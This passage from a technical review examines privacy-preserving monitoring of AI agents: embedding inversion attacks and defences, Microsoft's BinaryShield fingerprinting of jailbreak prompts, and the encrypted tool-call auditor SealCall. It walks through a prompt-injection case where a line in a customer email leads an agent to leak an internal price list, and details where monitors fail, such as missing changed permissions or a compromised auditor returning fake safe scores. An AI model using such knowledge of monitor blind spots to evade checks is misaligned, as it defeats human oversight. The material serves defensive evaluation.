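For many pairs of models, more than 95% of translated embeddings were closer to the right text than to any of about 8,000 others. For the best pairs, inverting the translated embeddings revealed some information from 80% of a sample of 50 Enron emails and 67% of a set of tweets, again as judged by a language model. For one pair, 50,000 stolen embeddings worked almost as well as a million, but 10,000 were nearly useless.

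A real thief would probably do worse, because the main experiments trained the translator on embeddings from two halves of the same collection of Wikipedia questions and answers. A thief with a law firm's embeddings would have to match them against public texts on other subjects. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues picked the best of several attempts.

### Wording, names and topics in longer texts

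Leaking a text's exact wording, a name or password in it, or its general topic can harm someone, but these leaks do not decrease at the same rate as texts get longer.

As passages get longer, the exact wording is the first thing lost. In the original tests on OpenAI's model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81, though the attack still recovered most of the individual words. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of embedding, the internal state of a language model after it has processed the last token. They recovered roughly half of the words in 16-token passages and a smaller share at 256 tokens, but the longer reconstructions were usually still about the right subject.

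| Measure | Short text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery (Morris and colleagues) | 60.9% at about 32 tokens | 8.0% at about 81 tokens |
| Word-level F1 in the same test | 96 | 84 |
| Word-level F1 with ZSinvert (Zhang and colleagues) | 52 at 16 tokens | 53 at 128 tokens |
| Word overlap, 0 to 1 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.46 at 16 tokens | 0.30 at 256 tokens |
| Topic score, 0 to 1, in the same study | about 0.9 at 16 tokens | 0.68 at 256 tokens |

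ZSinvert's flat score across text lengths overstates how well it recovers long texts, because long texts share more common words such as "the" and "of" by chance, which raises the score. The similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the target fell steadily with length.

There is less evidence on names and secrets. Morris and colleagues measured the recovery of names only in texts of 32 tokens. Seputis and Langerak tested recovery on real passwords from a 2015 leak, each embedded on its own. With the network for OpenAI's model, they recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With the network for GTR, they recovered none. The easy passwords averaged only three or four tokens and included, for example, a first name followed by two digits, which a language model can plausibly guess. An API key is a long random string, so it should be at least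 as hard to recover as the hard passwords, and a key in the middle of a longer message would probably be harder still.

Topics are the hardest thing to hide, because an embedding exists to represent them. Jha and colleagues inferred topics without reconstructing any text, by checking which of 19 topic labels lay closest to a tweet's translated embedding. The closest label was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, and the same technique did no better with full access to the original model. Medical records were better protected. With ten guesses from a list of 2,673 conditions, the attack named at least one correct condition for 9% to 36% of records when the two models had different underlying designs, compared with 76% to 100% with direct access to the model.

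How much of an agent's transcript can be recovered from embeddings depends a lot on how the monitor splits it. Even with very good compression, at three bits per token, a 50,000-token session would take 150,000 bits. No future attack could recover all of that text from a single 24,576-bit embedding, although an attack might well recover the subject and some details.

But most of the embedding models that Jha and colleagues tested accept no more than 512 tokens. A monitor using one of these would need about a hundred embeddings to cover the session, and a thief could attack each one separately. A monitor that embeds every tool call is even more exposed. The call that emails the quotation, including the customer's address and the file name, might be 30 tokens long, and exact recovery works best at about that length. However, tool calls look more like code than prose, and code was the hardest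 category for Elaasar and Lopes to recover, so the rates for prose may overstate the danger.

A monitor could protect the wording by embedding only whole sessions, if its model accepts texts that long. But one malicious line in a 50,000-token session would barely change the embedding, so the monitor would probably miss it. Detecting a prompt injection requires embedding short passages, which are the ones an attacker can reconstruct.

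### Noise, rounding and encryption

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to every number in an embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues tried this on GTR and measured search quality with a standard score for how well the top ten results are ranked. Noise with a typical size of 0.01 lowered the search score by 2% and reduced Vec2Text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value.

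Noise of 0.01 in each of an embedding's 768 numbers has a total length of 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28. If the embedding has a length of 1, as is usual, the noisy version still has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original, so searches mostly return the same results. With noise of 0.1, the similarity drops to about 0.34 and search stops working.

Vec2Text fails with noise of 0.01 because it relies on the exact difference between the embeddings of the target and the guess. ZSinvert depends only on which of its candidates is closest to the target, and the noise affects all of them about equally. Zhang and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 made almost no difference to ZSinvert's results. Noise of 0.1 cut its F1 score to between 30 and 38, but also made the embeddings useless for search. Search, too, depends on which embeddings are closest, so noise that leaves search usable will tend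 not to stop ZSinvert.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the embedding model without noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. Their attacker sees only noisy embeddings, even for texts that the attacker submits. This makes inversion harder for Vec2Text because the target and the guess carry separate noise, so their embeddings differ even when the guess is right. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another network to remove the noise first. Training it would normally require clean embeddings, but a statistical formula can estimate the network's error from noisy data alone if the size of the noise is known. The attacker can estimate that size by submitting the same text about ten times and measuring how much the embeddings vary. With denoising, the BLEU score was about two and a half times what Vec2Text achieved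 on noisy embeddings. Vec2Text's score was low, so the recovery is only partial, but it is enough that noisy embeddings can't be treated as anonymous.

The right amount of noise also depends on the model. In *DeepInvert* (2026), which attacked the internal states of language models, the same noise was about a sixth of the size of a typical value in one model and two-thirds in another, and the attack worked better on the first. A monitoring company that copied its noise setting from a published test on a different model could get far less protection than expected. *Eguard* (2024), which trained a network to remove the information that inversion needs, had a similar problem. On an embedding model the network had not been trained on, it gave less protection, and tasks such as judging a text's sentiment became less accurate.

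Quantisation rounds the numbers in an embedding so that they take up less space. Seputis and Langerak rounded GTR embeddings from 32 bits per number to 8 and tested them on five collections of documents. Search scores fell by 2% at most. Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on another. Seputis and Langerak note that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train for it, but they did not test this.

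8-bit rounding seems unlikely to stop ZSinvert either. In an embedding of length 1, no number is larger than 1, so rounding moves each number by at most about 0.004. ZSinvert still worked when the numbers were randomly shifted by around 0.01. The rounded embedding also has 6,144 bits, far more than the 480 that a 32-token text needs. BinaryShield, a system for sharing fingerprints of malicious prompts, removes much more information by keeping only one bit per number and flipping some of the bits at random.

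All of these losses were measured on searching documents or sorting them by sentiment. A monitor has to separate attacks from ordinary messages that may look very similar. For example, a customer might ask for a price list and an attacker for the internal price list. A 2% loss in search quality could mean a larger or smaller loss in the share of attacks caught, and the tests do not show which.

Encryption is the only one of these defences that does not depend on how clever the attack is. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a small language model encrypted embeddings to decode. The model wrote grammatical text unrelated to the original, and it did the same when given random numbers. A fluent reconstruction in any inversion study is therefore not evidence of a leak until someone compares it with the original.

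Encryption can preserve search quality, because anyone with the key can recover the original embeddings. But an ordinary encrypted database has to decrypt its embeddings to search them, and its operator can then recover text from them. To prevent this, the database has to compare the embeddings while they are still encrypted, as in the design by Luo and colleagues, and that takes much more computation.

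## BinaryShield: sharing fingerprints of malicious prompts

Comparing embeddings under encryption is slow. A faster idea is to reduce each embedding so that it keeps enough information for matching but too little to reveal the text. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) tried this at Microsoft in *BinaryShield*.

Large companies like Microsoft run many separate AI services, such as business assistants, consumer chatbots and coding agents. Privacy law and internal rules stop these services from sharing users' prompts with each other. If the business assistant's security team catches an attack, it cannot pass the prompt to the consumer chatbot's team, which could miss the same attack for months. A cloud provider has the same problem when one attacker targets two of its corporate customers.

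Antivirus companies have long exchanged hashes of malicious files, but hashes would miss reworded prompts. Full embeddings would catch them, but Elaasar and Lopes, among others, have found that attackers can often recover text from embeddings. BinaryShield is meant to match reworded prompts while making their text harder to recover than it is from full embeddings.

The BinaryShield paper uses "prompt injection" broadly to include jailbreaks, in which the user tries to persuade a model to break its safety rules. The attack prompts in its tests were jailbreaks, which affects how far the results apply to agents.

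### From prompt to fingerprint

When a service's own detector flags a prompt, software first replaces personal details with placeholders such as [PERSON] and [ACCOUNT]. In the paper's example, a request to move money out of a named man's bank account keeps its structure but loses these details. This is meant to protect people whose harmless prompts the detector flagged by mistake.

Next, BinaryShield computes an embedding of the redacted text and replaces each number in it with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the main tests, where embeddings have 768 numbers, this cuts each one from 24,576 bits to 768.

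BinaryShield then flips some of the bits at random. This is a version of randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner invented in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. As *BRR* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) describes it, each person secretly uses a spinner, and the outcome determines whether they answer truthfully or say yes regardless. One person's "yes" therefore proves little, but the researchers can still estimate the total because they know the odds.

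In BinaryShield, the probability of keeping each bit unchanged is

p = e^α ÷ (e^α + 1)

where α (alpha) is the privacy budget for one bit. At α = 0, p is one half and the output is pure noise. A larger α means fewer flips and less privacy.

Finally, the service attaches metadata to the fingerprint, such as the tools involved and the geographical region, and broadcasts both to the other services. Those services fingerprint their own past prompts in the same way and look for fingerprints that differ from the broadcast one in fewer than a set number of bits. They report back only the number of matches.

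### Counting the differing bits

Most of the tests used α = 2. Each bit then has about a 0.88 probability of staying the same, so about 92 of the 768 bits flip.

When two services receive the same prompt and each adds its own noise, a given bit will differ between their fingerprints if only one service flips it. The probability of this is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.21, so the fingerprints will differ in about 161 bits. Two unrelated fingerprints should differ in about half of their bits, or 384. A reworded attack falls in between, so the operator has to choose a cut-off for a match. In the test with ten words changed, the best cut-off was 276 bits.

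The figure of 384 is for random bit strings. Real prompts have things in common, such as being in English or asking for help, so some unrelated prompts will be closer together than that.

The receiving service has little need to add noise to its own fingerprints, because its old prompts are already inside its boundary. If it compared the broadcast fingerprint with fingerprints made without noise, those of identical prompts would differ in only about 92 bits, which would make matches easier to pick out. Noise in the stored fingerprints would help only if somebody stole them or the service kept them after deleting the prompts.

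### Matching reworded attacks

No public dataset records the same attacks hitting several services, so Gill and colleagues made one. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alter real jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected. Some versions had between one and 20 words replaced with synonyms, while others were complete paraphrases. The researchers paired each attack with its altered version, which it should match, and added an equal number of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, which should not match.

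BinaryShield was compared with SimHash, an older method that search engines have used to find near-duplicate web pages. SimHash assigns a fixed list of random numbers to each feature of a text, such as a word, adds up the lists position by position, and uses the signs of the totals as the text's code. Texts that share most of their words get similar codes, but a paraphrase that uses different words may not.

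BinaryShield and SimHash were both nearly perfect when up to ten words had changed. With 20 changed, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.99 and SimHash 0.96. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77.

Half of the pairs in this test are matches, so a program that called every pair a match would get an F1 score of 0.67. SimHash's 0.77 is not much better. At the noisiest setting in this test, α = 0.25, which flips about 336 of the 768 bits, BinaryShield scored 0.65. That is below the score for calling every pair a match, so the fingerprints had become useless. BinaryShield wrongly matched 821 harmless pairs at this setting, compared with 36 at α = 3.

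The score of 0.94 shows that BinaryShield can tell a paraphrase from an unrelated text even after discarding most of the embedding. It is much weaker evidence that BinaryShield can tell an attack from a harmless prompt, because the test didn't compare them. Many jailbreaks, for example, ask the model to play a character with no rules, and a novelist might make a similar request. The test also had no pairs of harmless prompts on the same subject, which would be much harder to tell apart than unrelated ones.

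GPT-4o's paraphrases may also be easier to match than an attacker's. GPT-4o was told to keep the intent and purpose of the original prompt, and a language model tends to do this by staying close to the original, whereas an attacker only needs the new version to work. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that other models and prompts might give different results, and that their cut-offs, which they chose on the test data, may not suit other attacks.

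Even on this fairly easy test, the error rate would be a problem in a large log. At α = 2, the precision was 0.92 and the recall 0.95. Because the test was balanced, this means about 8% of the unrelated pairs counted as matches. At that rate, searching 100,000 harmless prompts would return about 8,000 of them. An operator would need a stricter cut-off, which would miss more paraphrases, but the paper doesn't report how many more.

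### Finding one attack among 100,000 prompts

In a second, more realistic experiment, Gill and colleagues mixed their attacks into as many as 100,000 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then searched with one version of each attack and checked whether the other version ranked first.

| Log of 100,000 prompts | BinaryShield at α = 2 | Full embeddings |
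|---|---|---|
| Counterpart ranked first | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Counterpart in the top three | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| Counterpart in the top five | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| Time to search for 968 attacks | 0.38 seconds | 14.52 seconds |

BinaryShield is slightly less accurate than full embeddings, and the gap hardly grew with the size of the log. With 10,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the counterpart first 81.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for full embeddings. On WildJailbreak, another set of jailbreaks, the figures were 93.8% and 99.3%. These are good results for a method that discards so much information, and its speed would make it practical to search months of traffic.

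However, every search in this experiment had a correct match in the log. In real use, most services would never have received a given attack, but the search would still put some prompt at the top of the list. The service would need a cut-off to decide whether that prompt was a match, and ranking accuracy does not measure how often that decision would be wrong.

The fingerprints in the large test also seem to have been longer than those in the first experiment. The large test used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose embeddings normally contain 3,072 numbers, and the reported storage of 36.97 MB for 100,000 entries implies roughly 3,000 bits each. With four times as many bits, random flips average out better, so matching is easier at the same α. A 768-bit fingerprint might do worse than 79.2%. The extra bits also provide more data from which to learn about the prompt.

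### The budget for a whole fingerprint

The paper describes randomised response as giving "plausible deniability" and a mathematical upper bound on the privacy loss for each fingerprint, but α measures that bound for a single bit. At α = 2, a published 1 is 7.4 times as likely when the true bit is 1 as when it is 0. That leaves real doubt about the bit, much like the doubt about one answer in Warner's surveys.

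But all 768 bits of a fingerprint come from the same prompt, so their privacy budgets add up under the standard rule for combining differentially private results. Fernandes, Kawamoto and Murakami (2020) proved this in *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy* for a friend-recommendation design with nearly the same last two steps. In the worst case, the total budget ε is the number of bits multiplied by the budget per bit. For BinaryShield at α = 2, that is 768 × 2 = 1,536.

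At ε = 1,536, a result can be up to e^1,536 times more likely for one prompt than for another. That number has 668 digits, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The total ε for the longer fingerprints would be 6,144. The paper gives ε only for a single bit.

The worst case applies to two prompts whose clean fingerprints differ in every bit. Fernandes et al. and Carvalho et al. both proved a tighter bound, in which the budget is α multiplied by the number of bits that differ. Even if changing one detail in a prompt changed only five bits of its clean fingerprint, the budget would be 10, and some results would still be 22,000 times as likely for one version as for the other. Two unrelated prompts, which differ in about 384 bits, would have a budget of about 768.

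An engineer could instead choose a meaningful total privacy budget first and divide it equally among the bits, as *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* (2022) does. With a total of 1, each of the 768 bits would get 1/768, and BinaryShield would have to flip 49.97% of them. Even the noisiest setting in the table below has a total far above 1.

| α | Bits flipped, out of 768 | F1 on paraphrases | Total budget in the worst case |
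|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 | 192 |
| 1 | 207 | 0.80 | 768 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 | 1,536 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 | 2,304 |

A later experiment had the same problem. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, built a system for searching someone else's documents privately, in which the user sends a short binary code instead of a question. They tried randomised response with a budget of 16 for the whole 256-bit code. This flipped 46.1% of the bits, and the search kept only 5.7% of its normal quality. BinaryShield would flip the same share at α of about 0.16. In its own large-log test, BinaryShield ranked the right attack first 0% of the time at α = 0.1 and 14% at α = 0.75.

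A total privacy budget of 1,536 gives no useful assurance by itself, but it doesn't prove that a fingerprint leaks either. The budget limits what the most capable possible attacker could learn, and real attackers may learn much less. Hua and colleagues point out that the 2020 US Census used a budget of 19.61, and that large budgets can still prevent reconstruction in practice. The case for BinaryShield's privacy therefore has to rest on experiments.

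Deniability fails even without a clever attack. Someone at another service may suspect that a fingerprint came from a particular prompt. They can test this by running that prompt through the same redaction and embedding steps and counting the bits that differ from the fingerprint. If they are right, the count will be about 92, nearly always within 30 either way. If the prompt is unrelated, it will be near 384. BinaryShield uses the same comparison to find attacks, so any fingerprint that lets a service recognise an attack it has seen before will also let it recognise a harmless prompt that it can guess.

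The noise also protects a prompt less if a service fingerprints it several times, because BinaryShield's published procedure draws new noise each time and the flips tend to cancel out. A harmless template that staff use every day, and that the detector keeps flagging, would be exposed this way. Hua and colleagues avoid the problem by reusing the same noisy code whenever a user repeats a question.

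### Can anyone recover the prompt?

Confirming a guess is easier than recovering an unknown prompt. Gill and colleagues write that their noise makes reconstruction "practically impossible", but they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that their evaluation "does not assess resistance to reconstruction attacks". They call this a separate concern from the paper's focus, which is odd because preventing reconstruction is one of the system's four stated objectives.

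The BinaryShield paper reports how many bits flipped at each value of α, and the results closely matched the formula. At α = 1, the average was 206.45, and the formula predicts 206.5. This confirms that the software adds the intended noise. The paper also argues that privacy is maintained as long as the noisy fingerprint differs at all from the clean one, a standard that flipping a single bit would meet.

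Nobody appears to have published an attempt to invert BinaryShield's own fingerprints. The nearest evidence is from Hua and colleagues, who used the search method from ZSinvert to try to reconstruct 100 web documents from their own 256-bit codes and from full embeddings. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was close to the original's, as measured by an embedding model. The attack succeeded for 92% of full embeddings and 59% of binary codes without noise. It succeeded for 25% of binary codes when they added the least noise they tested to the numbers before taking their signs to make the codes.

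Keeping only the signs and adding noise each make reconstruction harder, but not impossible. A reconstruction also counts as successful if it recovers the gist, even if the wording differs. In one case, the original text was about a foundation that promotes high school bowling. The text reconstructed from the full embedding was about a non-profit bowling foundation, while the text reconstructed from the binary code was about a bank.

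The topic was much harder to hide. A program that guessed the topic of news articles scored 0.89 on a form of F1 with full embeddings, 0.88 with binary codes and 0.85 with the same loose noise. The score for guessing which of 50 people wrote a text fell much further, from 0.39 to 0.22 and then 0.17.

These results don't transfer directly to BinaryShield, which redacts the text first, uses longer codes and adds a different kind of noise. Information theory gives a rough estimate of whether the noise offsets the extra length. A bit that flips 12% of the time can convey at most 0.47 bits of information, so a 768-bit fingerprint can convey at most about 363 bits. That is more than the 256 bits in the noiseless codes that Hua and colleagues inverted, although those codes may use their bits more efficiently. So there is no good reason to assume that BinaryShield's fingerprints are safer.

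The same limit gives long prompts some protection. Even at three bits per token, 363 bits could hold only about 120 tokens of text, so no attack could recover the exact wording of a typical 500-token prompt from one such fingerprint. The limit doesn't protect short requests, and it is four times as high for a 3,072-bit fingerprint.

SimHash is a poor standard for judging privacy, although Gill and colleagues call it the "privacy-preserving baseline". Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, studied Google's abandoned FLoC advertising system, which used SimHash to summarise people's browsing histories. Using film ratings in place of browsing data, they reconstructed at least a tenth of the history for 30% of users from the hashes. Fernandes and colleagues also showed that this type of hash guarantees no privacy by itself. BinaryShield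 beats SimHash at matching, but the claim that it does so "while providing privacy" is unsupported, because neither method has been shown to provide it.

Redaction may well protect people more than the noise does. If the software removes a name before the embedding step, no attack on the fingerprint can recover it. But the software can miss names, as the authors acknowledge, and the remaining text can identify someone without naming them. If a lawyer's prompt describes an unannounced merger between the only two makers of a product, replacing the company names with placeholders will do little to hide which companies they are.

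BinaryShield adds no noise to the metadata. Gill and colleagues assume that the tools and the region are not sensitive, and they did not test this part of the design because no suitable public data exists. Their assumption is probably right for a consumer chatbot with millions of users in a region, but if a cloud provider has one large hospital as a customer in a small region, the metadata could identify the hospital.

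### Someone still has to read the prompts

BinaryShield creates a shareable fingerprint of a prompt only after a service's own detector has read and flagged the prompt. It therefore limits what other services learn about the prompt, but doesn't hide the content from that detector. This is a narrower aim than monitoring traffic without exposing its content.

Services can share fingerprints only of attacks that at least one of them detects. When Gill and colleagues tested a detector that combined GPT-4.1-nano with Microsoft's Prompt Shields, it caught 80.4% of 500 of their original attacks and 78.0% of the paraphrases. They present this as evidence that the paraphrases are still realistic attacks, but it also gives a rough idea of how much sharing could add.

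Suppose one service receives the originals and another receives the paraphrases. The second service's detector misses 22% of the paraphrases. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the first service will have flagged 80.4% of the corresponding originals, and matching will find 95% of those. Sharing would then catch about another 17% of the attacks, raising the total from 78% to about 95%. That would be a large improvement, but it is close to a best case, because two services with similar detectors will tend to miss the same attacks. The 95% matching rate also comes with the high rate of false matches described above.

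Sharing fingerprints also spreads false alarms. If the first detector wrongly flags a harmless prompt, every other service receives that prompt's fingerprint. A service that finds a match then has to decide how to respond, and checking properly requires reading the matching prompt in its own log.

The receiving services also have to keep fingerprints of ordinary traffic so that they have something to search. In the paper's example, ten services handle 100 million queries a day between them and keep fingerprints for 30 days. Each would hold about 300 million fingerprints, nearly all from people who did nothing wrong. These would take up 111 GB per service, compared with 7.1 TB for full embeddings, so storing them would be cheap. But a company that promises to keep no prompts after processing would have to explain why it keeps their fingerprints.

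The attacker in BinaryShield's threat model types prompts into a chat service, so the whole prompt is usually the attack. An attack on an agent can instead be a small part of the text it receives. In the quotation example, it is one line in a customer's otherwise ordinary email, so a fingerprint of the whole email would mostly match other emails about orders. The service would have to isolate the malicious line first, which the experiments did not cover. A fingerprint of that line would be more useful and less intrusive, since it would contain the attacker's words and little of the customer's.

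The paper reports no results from live services. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists a conference talk by Isak and Gill called "Developing & Deploying AI Fingerprints For Advanced Threat Detection", but the title does not establish that Microsoft uses BinaryShield.

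## SealCall: checking an agent's actions while they stay encrypted

SealCall encrypts the agent's data, whereas BinaryShield sends other services a readable fingerprint and relies on noise to protect the original prompt. Luo and colleagues built SealCall for cases like their quotation example. An outside auditor compares each proposed tool call with known unsafe calls without decrypting anything, and the result determines whether the call goes ahead.

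### Why the call alone is not enough

In the quotation example, the proposed email would look much the same with either version of the quotation attached. The user's request shows whether the recipient is the right customer, and the earlier tool results show whether the file came from the public folder or the internal one.

The monitor also has to track who supplied each piece of information. If the user typed the email address into the request, the agent has permission to use it. If the address appears only in an email the agent retrieved, a stranger may have put it there.

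### Checking one call

Luo and colleagues divide the work among three domains, which could belong to different organisations. The agent runs in one domain and proposes calls. The user's domain contains a controller, a trusted program that sits between the agent and its tools. The controller reads everything and holds the only decryption key. The auditor's domain receives encrypted numbers, calculates with them and returns encrypted results.

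The controller first selects context. It keeps the user's request and the proposed call, then searches earlier tool results for the values in the call's arguments, such as the address and the file name. For each value, it keeps the first two matches and the latest one, with up to 96 characters on either side and a label for the source. In the tests, this reduced the text to about a fifth of its original length.

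A search for exact values can miss important evidence. If the agent copied internal prices into the body of an email, the body as a whole would probably match nothing in the history, so the controller would not connect it with the price list. The search could also miss a malicious instruction in the customer's email if it were more than 96 characters away from the address.

Next, the controller uses a small embedding model to turn the selected text into 384 numbers. It adds several hundred more that describe the structure of the call, including the tool, the types of its arguments, and whether each value appeared in the request, the history, both or neither. A trained layer then condenses these into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, scaled to length 1. The layer is trained to move unsafe calls closer to known unsafe examples and safe calls further from them.

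The controller encrypts the vector and sends it to the auditor, which already holds encrypted vectors for one to 16 known unsafe calls. The auditor computes the similarity between the new vector and each of these. For vectors of length 1, the similarity is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to check encrypted actions because adding or multiplying encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product. SealCall uses a scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate decimal numbers. CKKS allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before it needs a slow refreshing step called bootstrapping, but a dot product is short enough to avoid that step.

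CKKS has no direct way to compare two encrypted numbers, so the auditor cannot easily pick out the highest similarity. It returns all of them, and the controller decrypts them and calculates the score

s = max(z · p₁, z · p₂, …, z · p_K)

where z is the vector for the proposed call and p₁ to p_K are the known unsafe calls. If s reaches a set threshold, the controller blocks the call.

CKKS arithmetic is approximate, but the largest error in SealCall's final score was only about 1.5 millionths. If every similarity is off by at most ε, the highest one is too, so the verdict can change only when the score is within ε of the threshold. The encrypted and unencrypted calculations gave the same verdict in all 760 comparisons, which also covered some other scoring methods.

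### Releasing only the call that passed

A verdict is useless if the agent can change the call afterwards. For example, the agent could get approval to send the public quotation and then send the internal one instead.

To prevent this, the controller saves a copy of the call's arguments before it contacts the auditor. It labels the request with a hash of the tool name, the call's identifier, a one-time code and a version number for the agent's current state. The controller runs the saved copy if a favourable verdict arrives in time and the call and state still match. Otherwise, the call stays blocked. SealCall passed all 36 tests of this mechanism, which included replaying old approvals and changing a call after the check.

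The version number tracks the agent's own history, so if the call refers to the attachment by its file name, the controller might not detect that someone else has replaced the file in the meantime. Blocking by default also means the agent can't use any monitored tools while the auditor is offline.

### Results on 1,252 tool calls

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 calls from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates prompt injection, and AgentHarm has users ask agents to do harmful things. Other researchers had already labelled 717 of the calls safe and 535 unsafe. Luo's team left out another 273 calls with an intermediate label, which probably made the test easier.

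SealCall achieved an F1 score of 0.840 in the test, with a false positive rate of 11.2%, using the threshold that gave the best F1 score on separate calibration data. Its F1 score was higher on AgentDojo (0.888) than on AgentHarm (0.745). A second threshold, meant to keep the false positive rate at 10%, produced a rate of 15.3%, with a recall of 82.3% and an F1 score of 0.812. An operator who calibrates SealCall on a few hundred calls therefore can't rely on getting the intended false positive rate.

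In the earlier example of a million calls a day with 100 attacks, a recall of 82.3% and a false positive rate of 15.3% would mean about 82 attacks caught and 153,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,900 would be real. The threshold with the better F1 score would still produce about 112,000 false alarms. These are worse than false alarms that are only logged, because each one stops an agent from doing legitimate work.

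The errors were also concentrated in the calls that matter most for the quotation example. The following table groups the calls by tool name, using the threshold meant for a 10% false positive rate. It leaves out calls that execute code because there were only 18.

| Type of call | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | 89.6% | 26.0% |
| Writing or changing data | 92.9% | 28.4% |
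| Publishing | 71.5% | 29.4% |
| Other | 62.2% | 8.3% |

At this setting, SealCall could block a quarter of the legitimate emails from a company's agents. Real traffic may be easier or harder than the benchmarks. The test might also overstate SealCall's performance, because its developers had looked at the same public data while designing it.

### Simpler detectors did better

Luo and colleagues also tried other scoring methods on the same data. Logistic regression multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It was more accurate than SealCall's comparison with known unsafe calls, and faster under encryption. A support vector machine, which can learn more complicated boundaries between safe and unsafe calls, was about as accurate as logistic regression but extremely slow.

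| Method | F1 at the 10% target | F1 at the other threshold | Encrypted scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall | 0.812 | 0.840 | 0.176 s |
| Logistic regression | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.889 | 0.905 | 15.267 s |
| Logistic regression on tool names only | 0.846 | not reported | not reported |

The advantage of SealCall's method is that a person can look up which known unsafe call was the closest match. That might help explain a verdict, but it doesn't seem worth missing more attacks and raising more false alarms.

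The result for tool names is more worrying. A detector that saw only the name of the tool, with no request, arguments or history, scored 0.846, against SealCall's 0.812 at the same kind of threshold. It beat SealCall on both benchmarks. The choice of tool must therefore reveal much of the answer in these benchmarks. In a real company's traffic, the same email tool would send both the public quotation and the leaked one, so the tool's name would not distinguish them.

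The tool name is metadata, but this result shows only that the benchmark requires little understanding of content, not that a monitor can do without content altogether. Removing the text embeddings from SealCall lowered its F1 score from 0.812 to 0.769, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

### When only the permission changes

Luo and colleagues tested the problem in the quotation example more directly in another experiment. They wrote 80 scenarios, each with a safe and an unsafe version in which the proposed call and the history were the same but the authorisation differed. Some scenarios changed whether the recipient was permitted, and others changed the permitted purpose, the authority of a source or a condition that had to be met first. Each version was worded in two ways, so the detector had to make four decisions per scenario.

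No method in the test, including SealCall and logistic regression, got all four decisions right in any of the 80 scenarios. Tossing a coin for each decision would get all four right in five scenarios on average. SealCall did worse than chance because it nearly always gave the safe and unsafe versions the same verdict. It told a matching pair apart correctly 1.3% of the time, compared with 25% for a coin.

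A simple program that knew the grammar of the scenarios got everything right, so the text contained the necessary information. The artificial scenarios used only two sentence patterns and did not resemble SealCall's training data. A detector trained on changes of permission might do much better.

In a separate test, an AI model reworded the user's request in 100 cases, and the new wording was intended to permit the same actions. SealCall's F1 score stayed at about 0.79. So SealCall handles different wording well, but it has not learned to detect changed permissions. In the quotation example, it would probably treat sending a file to an unauthorised customer much the same as sending it to an authorised one.

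The unencrypted version makes the same decisions, so encryption does not cause any of this. A better detector could use the same encrypted setup if its calculation were simple enough.

### The cost of encryption

Encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds per call on one thread of a laptop processor, about 9,000 times as long as the same calculation without encryption (about 19 microseconds). The encrypted version is still fast enough to use because the unencrypted calculation takes so little time.

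The controller's preparation took longer than the encrypted part. Computing the text embedding took about 0.485 seconds, and the whole check averaged 0.663 seconds without network delays. A task with 50 tool calls would take about half a minute longer. At a million calls a day, the encrypted scoring would keep about two processor threads constantly busy. The controller would upload about 331 gigabytes a day, because each encrypted vector is about a third of a megabyte.

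A large company can manage this overhead, but only because SealCall does so little of its computation on encrypted data. The embedding model runs on readable text inside the controller. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of ways to keep requests to language models private, reports that running an entire language model under homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running it normally.

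### What the auditor could still learn or fake

The auditor can still see the timing and layout of requests, so a burst at midnight would reveal that a company's agents were busy then. The auditor might learn more if it can also see what the agent does afterwards, for example by running one of the websites the agent visits.

Luo and colleagues assume that the auditor may try to learn the agent's data but follows the protocol. A dishonest auditor, or a criminal who had taken over its server, could ignore the agent's vector and return encrypted scores of zero. The controller would decrypt them, find no similarity to any known attack and let the call through. Matching each verdict to one tool call does not prevent this, because the false verdict would still be labelled with the correct call.

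Preventing it would require proof that the auditor did the agreed calculation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses special hardware for a similar problem. An agent's developer runs a published guardrail, a program that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs, inside an isolated part of an Amazon server. The hardware signs a statement of which code ran and what response it produced, so a user can check that the developer did not skip the guardrail.

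This slowed the guardrail and the agent's responses by 25% to 38%, and each signed statement took another 0.1 seconds. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. The signature proves that the guardrail ran, but not that its verdict was right. The content guardrail in the test, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Users also have to trust Amazon. The test system sent text to outside companies' AI models, so the content was not private from those companies.

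### Why not run the check yourself?

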